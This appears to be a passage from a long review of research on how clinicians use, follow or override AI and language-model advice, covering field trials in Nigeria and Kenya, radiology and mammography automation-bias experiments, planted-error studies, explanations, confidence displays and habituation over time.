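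The clinics' priorities may have contributed. The researchers had instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient had signs of severe heart disease, but their published example of its feedback begins with the blood pressure of a patient who had come about a joint problem. An on-site physician may have considered this a distraction from the patient's complaint, while an academic physician may have considered it the most valuable advice in the note. They would then be disagreeing about what a clinic visit is for, which a longer file would not resolve. One difficulty is that untreated high blood pressure mostly causes long-term harm, where the two groups' estimates were closest.

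The wording of the questions could also have hidden some benefits from the on-site physicians. Although they had better information from examining the patient, they judged each plan against their own diagnosis and treatment. If a physician had decided to leave the blood pressure alone, a health worker's plan to treat it could hardly count as an improvement.

### What the laboratory found

The laboratory test results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the plans. This table shows how many tests each plan included among patients with a known result. Abaluck and colleagues assumed some of the negative results, counting patients without relevant symptoms as negative.

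| Tests ordered (positive results) | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health worker, before feedback | 313 (13) | 27 (2) | 41 (4) |
| Health worker, after feedback | 290 (12) | 41 (3) | 65 (5) |
| On-site physician | 138 (9) | 14 (3) | 20 (4) |
| All positive cases | 15 | 15 | 49 |

The feedback removed 22 malaria tests that would have been negative, a modest saving, and one that would have been positive. In the positive case, the model gave sound advice to confirm that the test was positive before treating, but the health worker misapplied it by deleting the test and keeping the drug.

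For the other two conditions, the feedback led to 38 more tests, which found two more cases. For anaemia, one of the 24 additional tests (4%) was positive, whereas 11% of all patients in that group had anaemia, so the model was no better than random testing at identifying them. The additional tests might still be worthwhile because they cost only about 50 cents each.

Treatment did not measurably improve either. Before the feedback, 7.4% of treatment decisions for the three conditions were wrong given the test results. The error rate was 0.4 percentage points lower afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Most health workers had written that they would treat only after a positive test, which left few mistakes to correct. They also knew that researchers were watching them, and no patients were pressing them for drugs.

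The tests also show that the on-site physicians are an imperfect standard. In their initial plans, they ordered tests for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia and 9 of the 15 with malaria. The health workers had ordered tests for 13 of the 15 malaria cases, but they did so by testing more than half of the patients. The physicians learned the results before they rated the plans, so their ratings could take these cases into account.

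The laboratory tests can't settle the dispute between the two groups of reviewers because none of them concerned blood pressure. Settling it would require following patients with high blood pressure for years, or at least checking whether those who received a prescription took the drugs and had lower readings.

### Could the health workers tell good advice from bad?

The model suggested about 3.8 changes per patient, and health workers followed 34% of them. Of all the suggestions, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the on-site physician's plan, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had an unclear effect. Both the comparison with the physician's plan and the count of followed suggestions came from another language model, GPT-5.

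If health workers could recognize good advice, they should have followed much more of the helpful kind. The published averages imply these rates:

| Type of suggestion | Followed when it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Patient's history or examination | 24% | 23% |
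| All | 37% | 34% |

Health workers overrode 63% of the helpful suggestions and 66% of the unhelpful ones, so their overrides offered almost no protection against bad suggestions overall. They did better with prescriptions and advice for the patient. They could barely distinguish good suggestions about tests from bad ones, and more than half of these suggestions moved their plan away from the physician's.

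These figures are based on the assumption that the physician's plan was right. A suggestion to treat high blood pressure would count as unhelpful if the physician had ignored it, even if the academic physicians were right to value it. The health workers may therefore have been somewhat better judges than the table implies.

The health workers' notes might have misled the model. To test this, Abaluck and colleagues regenerated the feedback from the health worker's plan and the physician's description of the patient's symptoms and signs. Helpful suggestions about tests rose from 37 to 47 per 100 patients, and unhelpful ones fell from 49 to 42. Suggestions about prescriptions did not change significantly. Better notes would therefore have helped a little, but most of the unhelpful advice would have remained.

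### The same pattern in Kenya

A larger study of a similar tool relied on reviewers who read the records afterwards. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, examined 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a company in Nairobi. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Half the clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record during the visit. A green signal means the tool found no problem, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it.

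Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the visits with AI Consult. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors. Reviewers can judge a history only by what the clinician wrote down, so this reduction could reflect fuller notes as well as better questions. This is less of a concern for treatment errors, because the record shows which drugs the clinician prescribed.

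In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The study's authors worked for Penda, OpenAI and the county government. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), that clinicians with the tool "made fewer errors". More precisely, reviewers found fewer errors in those clinicians' records.

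Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients at Penda's clinics did better when clinicians had the tool. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
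| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the raw difference, probably because the two groups were split unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without, so clinics with sicker patients could distort the raw comparison. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures" without mentioning that the AI group had slightly more failures before adjustment.

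Treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors. The result therefore doesn't show that the tool is useless. An individual patient can benefit a great deal. WEMU reports the case of a four-month-old boy whose clinician thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, she heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist diagnosed a heart defect.

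Reviewers again favoured the assisted visits. In 2,000 records, the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* repeats this verdict in its title. But when Agweyu and colleagues checked specific decisions, they found no significant improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the care of high blood pressure or child malnutrition. Clinicians with the tool diagnosed new cases of high blood pressure slightly less often (4.7% compared with 5.5%), though this could be chance. Some of these checks involved only a few dozen patients and could have missed a real benefit.

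Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered only 28.4% of these responses justified.

The 71.6% judged unjustified is a share of all responses to alerts, not of overrides alone. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in 232 responses, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who followed some or all of it. The most common problem may have been that clinicians did only part of what the alert recommended.

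### When a second scan shows no clot

Follow-up can also test a diagnosis, but only if the disease would still be present by then. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism in one American hospital system, which introduced an AI program to detect these clots between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists rejected 30% of the program's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second.

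The rejection rate may have fallen because radiologists learned from later evidence that the program was usually right. They may also have become less willing to check it or to risk blame for ignoring a correct flag. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know whether the additional flags radiologists accepted were correct.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked for evidence in second scans done within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the program had not flagged, a radiologist and the program both found no clot in 54% of the second scans. This does not prove that the first diagnosis was wrong more than half of the time.

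But a clot can disappear within 30 days. The body gradually dissolves clots during treatment with anticoagulants, and small ones sometimes dissolve without it. The second scan may therefore be negative because the radiologist was right and the patient received the drug. Among patients in whom the radiologist and the program had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one on the second scan in only 36%, and it is unlikely that most of the others never had a clot.

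The samples are also very small. Judging from the published percentages and test statistics, only 48 patients with a radiologist-only diagnosis had a second scan, and 26 of those scans were negative. Another 26 patients had a second scan after a radiologist rejected the program's flag, and in 8 of them the radiologist and the program then both found a clot. The radiologist could have missed these clots the first time, or they could have formed later.

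Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan, presumably because they had new symptoms or their physicians had doubts, so they were also an unusual group. It would be better to have several specialists reread the first scans without knowing either verdict, since those images show what was there when the radiologist decided.

The paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged, but its table shows that deaths within 30 days of the first scan rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients after the program was introduced. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic, and far more of its scans came from emergency departments, so the mortality figures are weak evidence against the program and equally weak evidence that radiologists made good decisions with it.

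### Patients the algorithm cannot tell apart

Outcomes are more informative when researchers compare many patients whose recorded data are identical. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, group such patients to test whether clinicians use information that an algorithm doesn't have. Any algorithm that uses only the recorded data must give everyone in a group the same score. If the clinician's decisions still predict which of them will do badly, the clinician must be using other information.

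Suppose 200 patients have identical records, and 40 of them later have a serious bleed. The physician admits 100 and sends the other 100 home.

| | Serious bleed | No serious bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 30 | 70 |
| Sent home | 10 | 90 |

The algorithm would give each patient a 20% risk of bleeding. The physician has divided them into one group with a 30% risk and another with a 10% risk, perhaps because some looked pale or unsteady. The correlation between admission and bleeding is 0.25. If the physician had chosen whom to admit at random, it would be close to zero.

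Alur and colleagues tried this with 2,893 patients who came to an emergency department with bleeding from the gut. Physicians there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which estimates from nine pieces of information whether a patient needs hospital treatment. The researchers grouped patients who matched on all nine, which produced 669 groups, most with a handful of patients. Physicians' decisions seemed to contain additional information on average, but the groups were too small to show for which patients.

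Grouping patients by their total score gives larger groups. At most scores, including those just above and just below the score at which guidelines recommend admission, physicians' decisions still predicted who would have a serious problem. Their decisions therefore added information to this score, but a better algorithm might have extracted the same information from the nine inputs.

The paper's main method is a compromise between these two. It looks for groups within which no algorithm of a chosen type can predict the outcome much better than chance. In symbols, a group S qualifies if

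|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α for every algorithm f of that type.

X is the patient's recorded data, Y is the outcome, and α is a small number the researchers choose. The covariance measures whether the algorithm's predictions rise and fall with the outcome inside the group. When the algorithms were simple decision trees, more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics were reduced to seven groups, and physicians' judgement still added information. Physicians might add less if the algorithms were of a more powerful type.

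The test has an advantage over chart review. If the algorithm had recommended sending all 200 patients home, a reviewer who saw only their identical records might judge all 100 admissions unnecessary. The outcomes show that the physician had some unrecorded reason for choosing those patients.

Even if a physician knows something useful, their overrides may not be correct on balance. In the example, the physician admitted 70 people who had no serious bleed and sent home 10 who did. Whether that is better than following the algorithm depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The test also can't show which of the 100 admissions were justified, so it doesn't help judge a single override.

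Follow-up works best as a check on reviewers' verdicts when the clinician's decision can't affect the outcome or whether anyone notices it. Hospital treatment might prevent a bleed, making a good admission look needless. Closer monitoring might detect minor bleeds that would go unnoticed at home, making the physician look more perceptive. Researchers can reduce the second problem by following up all patients in the same way, but the first remains whenever the treatment works.

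## Experiments on clinicians given wrong AI advice

Outcomes are hard to interpret when the clinician's decision can change them. Experimenters avoid this problem by using cases whose right answer they already know. They show clinicians these cases with AI advice, deliberately include some wrong advice, and count how often the clinicians follow it.

### Why plant errors?

A review of cases where clinicians override the AI leaves out those where they accept a wrong recommendation. Experiments can include both. They can also show what clinicians would have decided without the advice, because researchers can ask for a diagnosis before showing the advice or randomly assign some participants to work without AI.

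That comparison matters because not everyone who agrees with wrong advice is misled by it. Suppose 10 of 100 physicians miss a fracture when they read an X-ray alone, and 30 miss it when software calls the X-ray normal. All 30 agreed with the wrong advice, but about 10 of them would probably have missed the fracture anyway, so the software misled only about 20.

Some researchers invent the wrong advice, which lets them control how bad it is. Others collect cases that a real program got wrong. These errors are more like the ones clinicians will see at work, but they tend to occur in cases that people also find hard.

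Two experiments from 2023 made it widely known that wrong AI advice can make clinicians less accurate. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians on acute respiratory failure. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that biased AI advice lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even when it came with explanations.

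### Cancers that the software missed

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues used mistakes made by a real AI program. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same images with a Lunit program that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen the images so that the program was wrong on 28 of them, missing the cancer in 14 and marking a healthy breast as suspicious in the other 14. Pathology or three years of follow-up established whether cancer was present.

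On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the program, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), concluded that readers had searched less. But a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain the loss of four or five cancers. Some readers may have looked straight at the lesion and dismissed it because the program had not marked it.

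Surprisingly, readers cleared more healthy women when the program had wrongly marked their images, and specificity on those images rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such mammogram. Six of the ten readers saw a suspicious area on it without the program, but only two did when the program had marked three areas.

Readers who simply obeyed the program would have done the opposite. The actual readers may have recalled fewer women in the second round, whatever the program marked, which would explain both lower sensitivity and higher specificity. Every reader did the round without AI first, so the design can't fully separate the program's effect from that of a second reading. However, Taib and colleagues found that eye movements changed only when the program was wrong, which is some evidence against a general change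 of habit. A better check would be whether readers also missed more of the 26 cancers that the program marked correctly, as they should have if they had grown reluctant to recall women.

A week later the same journal published a study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. Both studies can be right, although AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* presents them as pointing in opposite directions. Suppose a program marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses 10. If readers' detection rate rises by 10 points for the marked cancers and falls by 32 points for the others, they find nine more of the marked cancers and about three fewer of the others, so detection improves overall but the women whose cancers the program missed are worse off.

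### A wrong label that experience did not correct

Clinicians who read mammograms rarely learn on the same day whether they were right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would recognise wrong advice if they got immediate feedback. The analysis covered 223 physicians in two online experiments, 105 in one and 118 in the other.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels meant nothing, because both groups recovered at the same rate. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

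| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Drug works: 70% recover with it, 20% without* | | | |
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | – |
| Rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| *Drug is useless: 70% recover either way* | | | |
| Patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | – |
| Rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

When the drug worked, some patients missed out on it because the AI had labelled them less sensitive. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 labelled less sensitive. A physician who noticed only the recoveries would conclude that the AI had been right, although the difference came from the physician's own prescriptions.

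The physicians had less evidence against the labels than the study's wording suggests. A typical participant gave the working drug to about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, equal recovery rates are compatible with a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points. A physician who initially trusted the AI could reasonably have kept believing in a modest difference.

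That excuse doesn't apply to the useless drug. A typical participant saw 60 patients, about 34 who took the drug and 26 who didn't, and both groups recovered at the same rate. That is enough evidence to rule out a large benefit, but the physicians still rated the drug as moderately effective or better. Their average rating of 67.6 for the highly sensitive group is close to 70%, the share of treated patients who recovered. They may have based their ratings on that figure alone and ignored the patients who recovered without treatment.

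Only the first experiment measured the physicians' opinions of AI, and those opinions made no measurable difference to how they prescribed. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification can be sensible when a physician knows nothing about a disease, and that real patients come with a history, symptoms and other illnesses. The participants had only the label and the recoveries.

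### Flawed advice from a chatbot

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of them, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

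| | Unaltered advice | Errors in half of the advice | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, although the advice was wrong in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the cases with wrong advice. Some physicians also never looked at the advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

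The trial had no group without AI, so the size of the automation bias is uncertain. A physician who recognised a planted error and ignored it would still score lower than a colleague who had received the right answer, so part of the gap comes from missing correct advice rather than from following wrong advice. The result shows that physicians were still susceptible to automation bias after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training reduced it, because everyone had taken the course.

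### Good advice that clinicians reject

Clinicians can also lose accuracy by trusting their own judgment too much. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked three professors and ten residents at a hospital in Seoul to diagnose 100 images of the eardrum. Three months later, the same clinicians diagnosed the images again, with an AI program's predictions shown beside each image. The program gave the right main diagnosis for 95 of the images.

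In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the program's.

| Clinician's response | Readings | Final diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the program's diagnosis | 395 | 379 (96%) |
| Rejected it | 104 | 33 (32%) |

Professors rejected 34% of the differing recommendations and were right in 11 of 26 rejections. Junior residents rejected 20% and were right in 8 of 48.

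The published counts allow a close estimate of the two reliance measures defined earlier. Relative AI reliance was about 85%, because clinicians who started with a wrong diagnosis and saw a correct AI prediction adopted it in 379 of 443 to 448 readings. Relative self-reliance was between 68% and 72%, because clinicians who started with a correct diagnosis and saw a wrong prediction kept their diagnosis in between 28 of 41 and 33 of 46 readings. These are ranges because the study doesn't show exactly how five wrong diagnoses became right.

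By these percentages, the clinicians were better at accepting good advice than at resisting bad advice, but they made more errors by rejecting good advice. They rejected correct advice and ended up wrong in 64 to 69 of the differing readings, and gave up a correct diagnosis in 13. When a program is right 95% of the time, clinicians have far more opportunities to reject good advice than to follow bad advice.

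The count of 104 rejections leaves out another 33 readings in which the clinician's first diagnosis was right and matched the program's, but the clinician chose a different one three months later with the program's answer on the screen. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary variation between sessions, but they are still overrides, since the clinician saw a recommendation and decided differently. With these readings included, only about a quarter of the overrides were right. The clinicians' overall accuracy with AI was 90%, five percentage points below the program's.

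The reference standard probably overstates the program's accuracy. Two ear specialists labelled all the images used to train the program and the 100 used to test it, and the researchers discarded every image on which the two disagreed. The program had therefore learned to answer as these two specialists would. The professors, working alone, matched the specialists on only 79% of images, and some of their rejections of the program's advice may have been defensible. The clinicians also spent a median of three seconds on each image, which is little time to reconsider.

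### Giving the software too little weight

An economic experiment with professional radiologists helps explain why people reject accurate predictions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. The researchers compared these estimates with those of an ideal reader who combines both sources of information correctly.

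The ideal reader can work with odds. Suppose a radiologist thinks that a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a reading that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If the reading is independent of what the radiologist saw, the odds become 9 to 4, or 69%. In general,

log odds after the advice = log odds before + *w* × log(strength of the advice),

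where *w* is 1 for the ideal reader. A radiologist who gives the AI half of its proper weight (*w* = 0.5) multiplies the odds by √9 = 3 instead of 9. The result is odds of 3 to 4, or 43%. If radiologists treat everyone above 50%, this one will leave the patient untreated.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight relative to their own information. The radiologists also behaved as if the AI's prediction were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. If both rest on the same faint shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and a radiologist who counts that shadow twice will be too confident.

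Telling clinicians to trust AI more would not fix both mistakes, because a radiologist needs to give the AI more weight when it draws on something the radiologist missed and less when it repeats what the radiologist already knows. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to do this, it is usually better to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them work together.

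The health workers in Nigeria had a similar difficulty, since they overrode helpful suggestions almost as often as unhelpful ones.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A common proposal is to make clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the software's, so that they have their own opinion to compare with the advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own reasoning with theirs. One group saw GPT-4's opinion before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed, and could revise their answers after seeing GPT-4's opinion.

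| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary references only | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first.

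This is weak evidence against having physicians decide before they see the AI's opinion. Everett and colleagues did not add errors to GPT-4's advice, and GPT-4 was usually right, so physicians who relied on it heavily would do well. An independent first opinion should help when the AI is wrong. In the group that answered first, the score for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of 146 cases after the physician saw the AI's opinion, and rose in 52.

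The comparison with ordinary references also lacks a separate control group. According to the trial's 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, the 75% comes from the first answers of the group that later received a second opinion, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

The second opinion was not independent either. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the physicians pasted in the case and their answer together. In a sample of 29 of these cases, GPT-4 listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14, compared with 1 of 29 when it was not given the physician's answer. A physician who makes a mistake and then finds it on the AI's list may take this as confirmation. Software that asks for the clinician's decision first should therefore withhold that decision from the model until the model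 has answered.

### Do explanations help?

Explanations should, in theory, help clinicians spot bad reasoning behind a recommendation. An August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* tested this with lay people and primary care physicians who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some saw only the AI's diagnosis, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model or pictures of similar conditions.

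*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports that when the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 21.1% with a written explanation and by 14.6% without one. When the AI was right, explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the diagnosis alone did. The explanations made them follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. If these figures are percentage points, lay people would gain from explained advice only if the AI were right more than about 61% of the time.

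Physicians were harder to mislead. AI improved their accuracy by 25.8% without explanations and by 17.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations made them better at judging when they were right. This could help in a clinic, because a physician who is rightly unsure can order a test or ask a colleague.

Other experiments found that explanations protect people from errors. In one, radiologists read mammograms with manipulated AI advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image the AI based its assessment on, cut automation bias among junior radiologists from 41.7% to 20.0%. Senior radiologists still made a biased decision in about one in six of the manipulated cases.

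*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an even better result with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

| What participants saw with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
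| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These percentages imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. Only the participants with explanations from a language model did better than they would have by copying every AI answer.

The results of these studies may differ largely because some explanations are easier to check than others. An attentive reader can find the flaw in the argument for an LSAT answer because the whole argument is on the page, and a radiologist can look at the area a heatmap highlights. A lay person who reads that a mole has an "irregular border" can't easily tell whether it is irregular enough to matter, and the fluent text sounds convincing. This theory doesn't account for Jabbour's experiment, in which image-based explanations did not protect clinicians from wrong advice.

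### Showing how sure the software is

Software can also display the probability that its answer is right. Dratsch suggested this after his mammography experiment, according to RSNA, the society that publishes *Radiology*. In the LSAT study, seeing probabilities helped people correct wrong answers but made them reject more right ones, and their final accuracy was no better than when they saw only the answer.

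A trial with physicians had more success. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is on tests, and each recommendation came with a traffic light and a score supplied by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

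This is the most direct evidence that a display can protect physicians from wrong advice, but the trial may overstate how well the traffic light works. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations by hand, and other language models could probably spot many of them. ChatGPT's own mistakes may come from gaps in medical knowledge that several models share. Those models would then all approve the wrong advice, and a green light would make the physician more likely to follow it. A trial that used ChatGPT's own errors could show how often this happens.

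The trial also can't separate the traffic light from the information about ChatGPT's usual accuracy, because the same physicians received both.

### Getting used to the software

Most of these experiments last an hour or two, while a clinician may use the same software for years. In the American hospital system that introduced AI to detect lung clots, radiologists rejected far fewer of its positive findings by the second year. An experiment there in the first year would have given different results from one in the second.

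*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 of the trials dealt with the possibility that people change as they use the software. The paper defines four effects that a trial should measure, which are easiest to understand with invented results.

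| Clinicians' experience | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Never used the software | 75% |
| Using it for the first time | 83% |
| Using it after six months of use | 79% |
| Working without it after six months of use | 71% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 83 − 75 = 8 points. The habituation effect is the change with repeated use, 79 − 83 = −4 points, perhaps because clinicians have stopped checking. The global effect is their sum, a gain of 4 points over clinicians who never had the software. The skilling effect is the difference between clinicians who have lost the software and those who never had it, 71 − 75 = −4 points. A negative value suggests that the clinicians' skills have declined.

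A trial that reported only the 4-point gain would not show that half of the original benefit had disappeared. The hospital might then buy better software when it needed to keep its clinicians attentive.

In many trials, clinicians see AI advice for only some of their patients, chosen at random. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the estimate of the advice's effect, because using the advice on some patients may change how a clinician works on the others. They propose giving some clinicians the software throughout the trial, never giving it to others, and having further groups start or stop using it at randomly chosen times. They tested this design in simulations, and it would need more clinicians than a simpler trial to reach the same precision.

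### Does a clinician improve on the software?

If clinicians follow some bad advice and reject some good advice, a hospital may wonder whether they should review the software's decisions at all. People who argue about this often make different comparisons, because clinicians using AI can do better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. The ear specialists improved from 64% to 90% with AI, while the program alone scored 95%.

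Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. This makes sense because someone worse at a task will usually also be worse at judging which answers to overrule.

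Studies of language models fit this pattern fairly well. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave physicians access to GPT-4 and found no significant improvement in their diagnoses. Everett and colleagues, who used the same written cases, report that GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% in that trial, compared with 74% for physicians using ordinary references. In their own trial, the gap between physicians with AI and AI alone was small enough that it could have been due to chance. They attribute the smaller gap to a design that made GPT-4 compare its reasoning with the physician's, but the two trials had different participants and took place at different times.

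*AI Consilium* (2026) cites recent meta-analyses in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one, though results differed widely between studies and the risk of publication bias was substantial. These findings support giving clinicians a language model, but they don't show that clinicians' review improves on the model's own answers.

Emanuel and colleagues discussed the question in *JAMA* in August 2026, and the American Medical Association raised an objection about simulations. The objection has merit, because a written case leaves much of a clinician's contribution untested. In the cases that Goh and Everett used, a clinician had already taken the history, examined the patient, ordered tests and written down the findings, so a language model reading the case starts from that work.

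But the objection doesn't prove that clinicians improve on AI in real care. Trials such as the one at Penda's clinics in Kenya compare clinicians who have the software with clinicians who don't, and no group of patients receives the software's decisions unreviewed. The trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* had no such group either. General cardiologists found clinically significant invented statements in 6.5% of the model's responses and usually caught them, and cardiologists who used the model made fewer errors overall. The researchers call unsupervised use of the model premature but acknowledge that their trial didn't test it.

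The answer probably differs between tasks. If an image contains all the relevant information, a clinician can add little to a program that is right 95% of the time. If a treatment decision depends on an examination and on what the patient wants, the software may lack many of the relevant facts. A hospital can't determine which of these situations it is in from an average over 106 experiments.

### What written cases leave out

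Experiments need many errors to measure how clinicians respond to them, so the AI they use is usually wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. The advice was wrong in half of the cases for one group in Qazi's trial, and in 47% of the mammograms that Taib and colleagues chose. If a planted error lowers performance by 28 points and real software is wrong in 5% of cases, the average loss across all cases is 1.4 points, which the benefit of correct advice could easily outweigh.

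The loss for each error could be larger in practice, though, because a physician who notices two mistakes in the first hour will start to check everything, while one who sees a mistake every few weeks may stop checking. Dratsch and colleagues imitated infrequent errors by making their first ten suggestions correct, but ten correct suggestions don't closely reproduce the effect of a year of them.

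The absence of a patient could make participants either more or less likely to follow bad advice. Seeing a patient gasp for breath is a stronger warning against advice to rest at home than reading about it, but a clinician with a full waiting room has less time to question the advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 experiment in which AI made suggestions during a spoken consultation, gets closer to these conditions and still found a sign of overreliance. Some studies of scans don't show participants the scans. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also from 2026, gave trainees written descriptions of breast images, so it can't show how they would react to the images themselves.

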